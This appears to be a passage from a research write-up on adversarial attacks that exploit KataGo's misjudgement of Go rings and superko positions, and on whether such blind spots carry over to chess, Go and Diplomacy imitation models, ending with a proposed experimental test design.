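3. KataGo would like to play *q* and capture the stone on *r*. But that would leave one KataGo stone on *q* with *p* and *r* empty, which is exactly the board before the gift, so the rule forbids it.

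KataGo has to play elsewhere first, which gives the adversary time to rescue a neighbouring group that had looked dead. KataGo can avoid the disaster simply by not playing *p*.

The mistake is surprising because KataGo's input marks moves that the superko rule forbids, and because the gift would gain nothing even without the rule. David Wu, KataGo's main developer, found that the network's predictions in these positions stayed the same when he changed the superko rule. He suspects that the network has learned to ignore the rule because it almost never matters, and because similar shapes are harmless in ordinary games. The sequence takes only two or three moves, so search corrects this error more easily than it corrects misjudged rings, and the attack is much less effective at high visit counts.

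### Nine rounds of attack and defence

After KataGo was trained against one attack, a new attack could still beat it, so Tseng and colleagues also tried training KataGo and the adversary in turn. In each of nine rounds, they first trained KataGo on a mix of games, 18% against the latest adversary and the rest self-play. They then trained the adversary to beat the improved KataGo.

With at least 16 visits, each new version of KataGo usually beat all the adversaries it had already played. But the final adversary won 59% of games against the final version of KataGo at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Training this adversary took 26% as much compute as training the program it attacked, counting all the earlier rounds.

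Tseng and colleagues then trained a separate adversary that had not taken part in the nine rounds. Trained with under 5% of the victim's training compute, it won 81% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. The page *Iterated adversarial training* describes how the adversary builds a large ring. It first gets KataGo to form "bamboo joints", pairs of stones separated by two empty points, which are often an efficient way to connect stones in normal play. These joints gradually become parts of the ring.

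The nine rounds made KataGo more resistant to new attacks at high visits, but also weaker than the original 2022 network, which won 66% of their games at 4,096 visits each. Finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues suggest that more efficient ways of producing many different attacks might eventually cover enough cases.

### Why KataGo misjudges rings

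Wu offers an explanation in a comment on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's network was convolutional at that time, so each layer mainly combined information from neighbouring points. To judge a large group, the network had to pass information about liberties from stone to stone over many layers. Wu thinks that it learned a simple way of doing this that works in more than 99.9% of cases but fails on rings. On a ring, for example, information can travel round to where it started. If the network then counted the same liberties again, it would judge a group close to capture to be safe.

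According to Wu, self-play did not correct the error because rings that decide a game are rare. Even in top professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years. He was more than 70% confident that the combination of convolution and scarce data was the main reason.

The scarcity of data also helps explain why the repairs didn't hold. Rings differ in size and number of liberties, and the stones inside may be alive, dead or undecided. A network without a general method for rings might have to learn many of these combinations separately, while an adversary needs to find only one that the network hasn't learned.

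In the forum discussion *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a Go player, RobertJasiek, objected that the explanation was guesswork about a black box, because nobody had examined the network to find out whether it has any such method. Wang and colleagues' study of KataGo's activations only partly addresses this objection. They compared two boards that differ by a single stone, with a ring complete on one and open on the other. The network's activations on the two boards were fairly similar up to layer 25, but at layer 26 a few channels, which are separate sets of activations covering the whole board, differed sharply. Training on ring positions changed the same channels in a similar way.

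These results suggest where in the network the problem lies, but not that KataGo counts liberties twice or uses the method Wu describes. They are also only correlations. To test whether these channels cause the mistake, researchers would have to alter them during play, as Li and colleagues did with Othello-GPT's internal board, and see whether KataGo then defends its ring. Convolution's role is also doubtful, because Tseng and colleagues later found the same weakness in a transformer. Rarity in self-play remains the more plausible part of the explanation.

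### KataGo in 2026

KataGo's ordinary play is still far above human level. In July 2026 it played three games in Seoul against Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, who received a two-stone handicap. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin won 2–1. The handicap gave him an estimated 99% chance of winning when the deciding game began, and he kept it above 95% by building territory and avoiding complicated fights. Shin said before the match that beating AI in an even game was currently impossible, according to IBTimes Australia's *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* (2026). His win reflects the large handicap and careful play, and neither report describes him capturing a ring.

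KataGo has also released transformer networks. AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, claims in *Transformers are here* that they give significantly stronger analysis of ordinary games, with fewer misreadings in complicated fights. The newest official network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, so their results don't show whether the current networks can defend a ring against an adversary trained to beat them.

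## Whether the Go weaknesses carry over to models trained on recorded moves

A weakness like KataGo's could carry over to another system in three ways. The ring attack itself might beat the other system, training an opponent against a frozen version of that system might reveal a different weakness, or the cause of KataGo's mistake might produce a similar one. The ring attack has beaten several other Go programs. The evidence on the training method and the cause comes mostly from programs that receive the board position as input, so it is still unclear whether the weakness carries over to move-sequence models.

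### The same attack on other Go programs

Wang and colleagues trained an adversary against KataGo, then tested it against two other superhuman programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. It won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the adversary loses to amateurs, and a player that weak would normally win almost no games against either program. The adversary was also at a disadvantage because its look-ahead search used KataGo's network to predict the other programs' replies.

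People, who can adapt to unexpected replies, did better. According to *Human games*, a page on the project's website, Kellin Pelrine won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits and also beat it at 100,000 visits. Wang and colleagues report that other players have used rings to beat ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai.

The general ring strategy therefore seems to transfer better than any one trained adversary. Tests on older versions of KataGo also support this. The adversary that beat the 2022 network did poorly against a much earlier version, and an attack that worked on that earlier version did poorly against later ones.

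### A Go program built on a transformer

The affected programs are probably all convolutional networks trained by self-play, although FineArt and Golaxy are closed-source. To test whether convolution caused the weaknesses, Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a vision transformer, which can directly relate any part of the board to any other. It has 16 layers and learned by self-play for 563 V100 GPU-days. They estimate that it matches the best professionals at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals at 65,536 visits.

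| Attacker | Transformer program's visits | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original adversary, trained only against KataGo | 512 | Won 2.5% of games |
| Adversary trained further against the transformer program | 65,536 | Won 78% of games |
| Pelrine | 65,536 | Won the published game |

These results rule out convolution as the only cause of the weakness, though it may still have contributed to KataGo's mistakes. The transformer program misjudged rings even on 11×11 boards, which counts against the idea that the error arises only when information has to travel a long way around a large group.

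The program shared another weakness with earlier ones. *Vision transformer*, also on the project's website, describes the program's loss to the professional Ryan Li after misplaying the "flying dagger", a complicated corner opening. KataGo had trained on specially constructed positions to correct this weakness, but the transformer program had not. Since the transformer shared both weaknesses with programs that used a different kind of network, self-play is a more likely cause than the architecture.

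The experiment removes only one difference between the Go programs and move-sequence models, the architecture. The transformer program still receives the board position as input, learns from its own games and uses look-ahead search, none of which a move-sequence model normally does.

### Go networks trained on finished games

Some Go networks have learned from recorded games instead of self-play. Tseng and colleagues mention two projects that trained transformers, or networks that are partly transformers, on games played by humans and convolutional programs. One of these networks, a hybrid of transformer and convolutional designs, was more robust than a convolutional network of similar size but still failed on a set of ring positions.

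In the discussion of *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, a member of Wang and colleagues' team reports that the team trained convolutional networks on KataGo's old self-play games, with each layer combining information from a wider area. The change did not reduce the problem.

A network can therefore have the weakness without generating its own training games. But if the recorded games came from programs that misjudge rings, the network may have learned the misjudgement from them. Testing a network trained only on human games would give clearer evidence. KataGo has such a network, and *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) describes it as predicting the moves of players of a given strength and era. There seems to be no published attack on it.

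### Rare positions in human records

The main reason to think the same cause affects models trained on recorded moves is that human game records have gaps too. Rings of stones rarely decide games between professionals, just as they rarely decided KataGo's self-play games. Move-sequence models also normally lack the look-ahead search that partly protected KataGo.

Viano, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation*, analyse mathematically when an opponent can exploit a player trained on expert games. In simplified form, their measure of the difficulty is

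*C* = max over positions *x* of *ν*ₐ(*x*) / *ν*ᵣ(*x*)

where *ν*ᵣ(*x*) is how often position *x* occurs in the records, and *ν*ₐ(*x*) is how often it would occur if one player tried to exploit an imitator's mistakes while the other played like the expert. Suppose a position occurs in one recorded game in 10,000, but an attacker can reach it in every game. Then *C* is at least 10,000. In the worst case, where nothing learned in one position helps in another, the number of games needed to guarantee a safe imitator grows with *C*². That would be 100 million times as many games as when *C* is 1. If the position never occurs in the records, no number of games is enough.

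Networks usually do better than this worst case because they generalise. Viano and colleagues tested imitators on a small grid game with 72 states. With two ways of describing the states, the imitators fitted the expert's moves perfectly but could still be exploited. With a third, based on a simple neural network, they were almost impossible to exploit. Whether a gap in the records becomes a blind spot therefore depends on how well the model generalises.

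The analysis also assumes that the recorded players make no exploitable mistakes, but human players often do. Those mistakes may be an advantage in training data. In self-play, both sides use the same network, so if it wrongly evaluates a ring as safe, neither side is likely to attack the ring and expose the error. Tseng and colleagues suggest that playing only against an equal that reasons the same way discourages exploration. Human players disagree with one another, set traps and make mistakes that a strong self-play program would avoid, so their games may cover positions that self-play misses.

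Next-token training does not use the result of the game. When one player overlooks a threat and the other punishes the mistake, the model learns to predict both moves. A model trained on human records might therefore learn to attack a weak ring of stones without learning to defend one.

Balogh and Jelasity's attacks show that an opponent can steer move-sequence models into positions where their predictions become unreliable, but causing a model to predict an illegal move doesn't show that it would lose the game. If software rejected the illegal move and took the model's next choice, that choice might be good. Some of the easiest models to attack had also trained on random games, so they had little skill even without an attack.

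### Opponents trained against imitation players

No published study seems to have trained an opponent that, using only legal moves, beats Maia, Chess-GPT or a Go network trained on human games. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a set of chess networks that each imitate players at one rating level and don't use look-ahead search.

Maia sometimes repeats positions when it is winning and so fails to win the game, a weakness that an opponent might exploit. A Lichess post about common faults in bots on the site gives examples, even from a version of Maia that searches ten positions per move. A move-sequence model receives the whole game record, so it could in principle learn to avoid repetition.

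Researchers have trained opponents to beat chess programs, but not imitation players. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) applied a method similar to Wang and colleagues' to programs trained by self-play in chess and Go. Wang and colleagues report that the 2020 attack's success rate was 90% against a Go network without search and 65% against the same network with 800 visits. Without search, the chess network couldn't beat Stockfish's lowest level, so beating it without search would be weak evidence of a blind spot.

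The closest test on a player trained by imitation comes from Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players reveal their orders at the same time. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) describes a network trained to imitate human games and an opponent trained to exploit it, which played against six copies of the network. If all seven players were equally good, each would average 14.3% of the score, but the opponent reached at least 54%.

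The same study tested two programs that search one move ahead. BRBot chooses the best response to the moves that the imitation network predicts for the other players. SearchBot looks for a strategy that is hard to exploit. Two human experts were also invited to look for weaknesses. The table shows the average score of one player against six copies of another.

| Single player | Against six imitation players | Against six SearchBots |
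|---|---|---|
| BRBot | 69.3% | 11.1% |
| SearchBot | 52.7% | 14.3% (by symmetry) |
| Human experts | 22.5% | 5.7% |

BRBot did better than SearchBot against the imitation players but scored below 14.3% against SearchBot itself. This suggests that part of its success came from exploiting the imitators' habits. The experts' scores fell sharply when the program used search, even though they played SearchBot last and had more practice. But SearchBot is also a stronger player, so the fall does not measure exploitability alone.

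These results may not apply to chess or Go. The Diplomacy network takes the board as input, and predictable play is a bigger disadvantage when everyone moves at once. It is also unclear whether imitation makes a player easier to exploit than other kinds of training. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) compared an imitation player with programs improved through reinforcement learning. Some of those programs were less exploitable when the attacker could sample only a few of their moves, but the results were less clear with the best attacks.

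Viano and colleagues tested imitation in Connect Four, where the first player can always force a win. They trained a network to copy a perfect first player, then measured how often it won. For a second network, they added positions reached by an exploring opponent, labelled with the perfect player's moves. The solver in the table is a perfect player that makes more random moves at higher noise levels.

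| Opponent | Ordinary imitator's wins | Wins after extra positions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to beat the network | 0% | 21% |
| Solver, noise level 1 | 0% | 32% |
| Solver, noise level 3 | 21% | 81% |
| Solver, noise level 5 | 54% | 97% |

The ordinary imitator never beat its trained opponent, but it never beat the least noisy solver either, so its failure against the trained opponent could reflect general weakness. Its 54% win rate against the noisiest solver, the weakest opponent in the test, is more informative, because the imitator had copied a player that always wins from this side. The solver's mistakes presumably led to positions that perfect players never reach. The large improvement after training on extra positions supports this explanation.

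### Designing a decisive test

A convincing test on a move-sequence model would have to show that an opponent wins by exploiting a specific weakness rather than by playing better. The next-token model that Balogh and Jelasity trained on Lichess games would be a suitable target. So would Allie, a transformer described in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), which receives the full move history. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that Allie predicts 55.7% of human moves correctly without search. Allie also learned to predict thinking times and game results, so it is not strictly a move-sequence model.

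The test could work as follows:

1. Freeze the victim. Whenever it chooses an illegal move or a false ending, substitute its most likely legal move.
2. Train an adversary to win against it, using Wang and colleagues' method.
3. Play test games from openings that the adversary has not trained on, with the victim sampling its moves.
4. Measure the ratings of both players in games against many other opponents.
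5. Have the adversary play a control victim with the same rating but different training.
6. Look for a common feature in the lost positions, then test the victim on new positions with that feature.

The test needs new openings and sampling because an adversary could otherwise memorise one winning game and repeat it. Maia's Lichess bots use opening books because the networks always play the same move in a given position, according to a copy of Maia's documentation on Ecosyste.ms. The openings should come from ordinary human games. Chess-GPT plays much worse after random openings, so random moves would weaken the victim before the adversary did anything.

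The victim's rating must be measured under the test conditions, because the ratings of the players it imitates do not reliably predict it. *ChessArena* (2025) rates the version of Maia trained on 1100-rated players at about 1600. Maia's documentation attributes this kind of difference to the networks playing the average move of players at a given level, which is better than those players' typical play. At the other end of the range, *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) reports that the version trained on players rated 1900 to 1999 seems weaker than those players in all but the fastest games.

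Suppose the victim's measured rating is 1500. The Elo formula then gives these expected scores for adversaries of different strengths:

| Adversary's rating against other players | Expected score against the victim |
|---|---|
| 900 | 3.1% |
| 1200 | 15.1% |
| 1500 | 50% |
| 1800 | 84.9% |
| 2500 | 99.7% |

An adversary rated 900 should therefore score about 31 points in 1,000 games. If it scored 600, it would be performing at a rating of about 1570, which is 670 rating points above its own. That would be strong evidence of a weakness specific to the victim.

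The Elo formula is less reliable when the rating difference is this large, so the control victim provides an important check. If the adversary scores 60% against the move-sequence model and about 3% against an equally strong control, the formula can't be responsible for the difference. Different controls would also help to identify the cause:

- **A board-reading network trained on the same games:** If it fails in the same positions, the lack of a board is probably not the cause.
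- **A network trained by self-play:** If only the imitation player fails, learning from human records is a likely cause.
- **The same victim with look-ahead search:** If the failures disappear, search can correct them, as it partly did for KataGo. Search would also make the victim stronger, so researchers would have to calculate the expected score again.

The adversary might also learn that playing like a beginner makes the victim play like one too. It could exploit this, but the weakness would lie in how the victim responds to the earlier moves, not in how it handles a particular kind of position. To tell the two apart, researchers could use more ordinary moves to reach some of the positions where the victim went wrong, then check whether it still makes the same mistake.

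If researchers fail to find a weak adversary that beats the victim, the victim may still have blind spots. The easiest way to beat a player rated 1500 may be to learn reasonably good chess, and training would probably lead the adversary to do so. KataGo is so strong that its adversary could hardly have won by playing well. Researchers could reduce the problem by choosing the strongest available victim and by testing versions of the adversary saved throughout training, in case an early one wins before it has learned to play well.

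If an adversary succeeds, the last step is to check whether its method works more generally. In chess, the lost positions might share a feature such as a newly promoted piece or a particular kind of pin. Researchers could then create new games that lead to positions with that feature and compare the victim's mistakes with the control's. They could also ask a human player to study the adversary's games and try to beat the victim the same way, as Pelrine did with KataGo.
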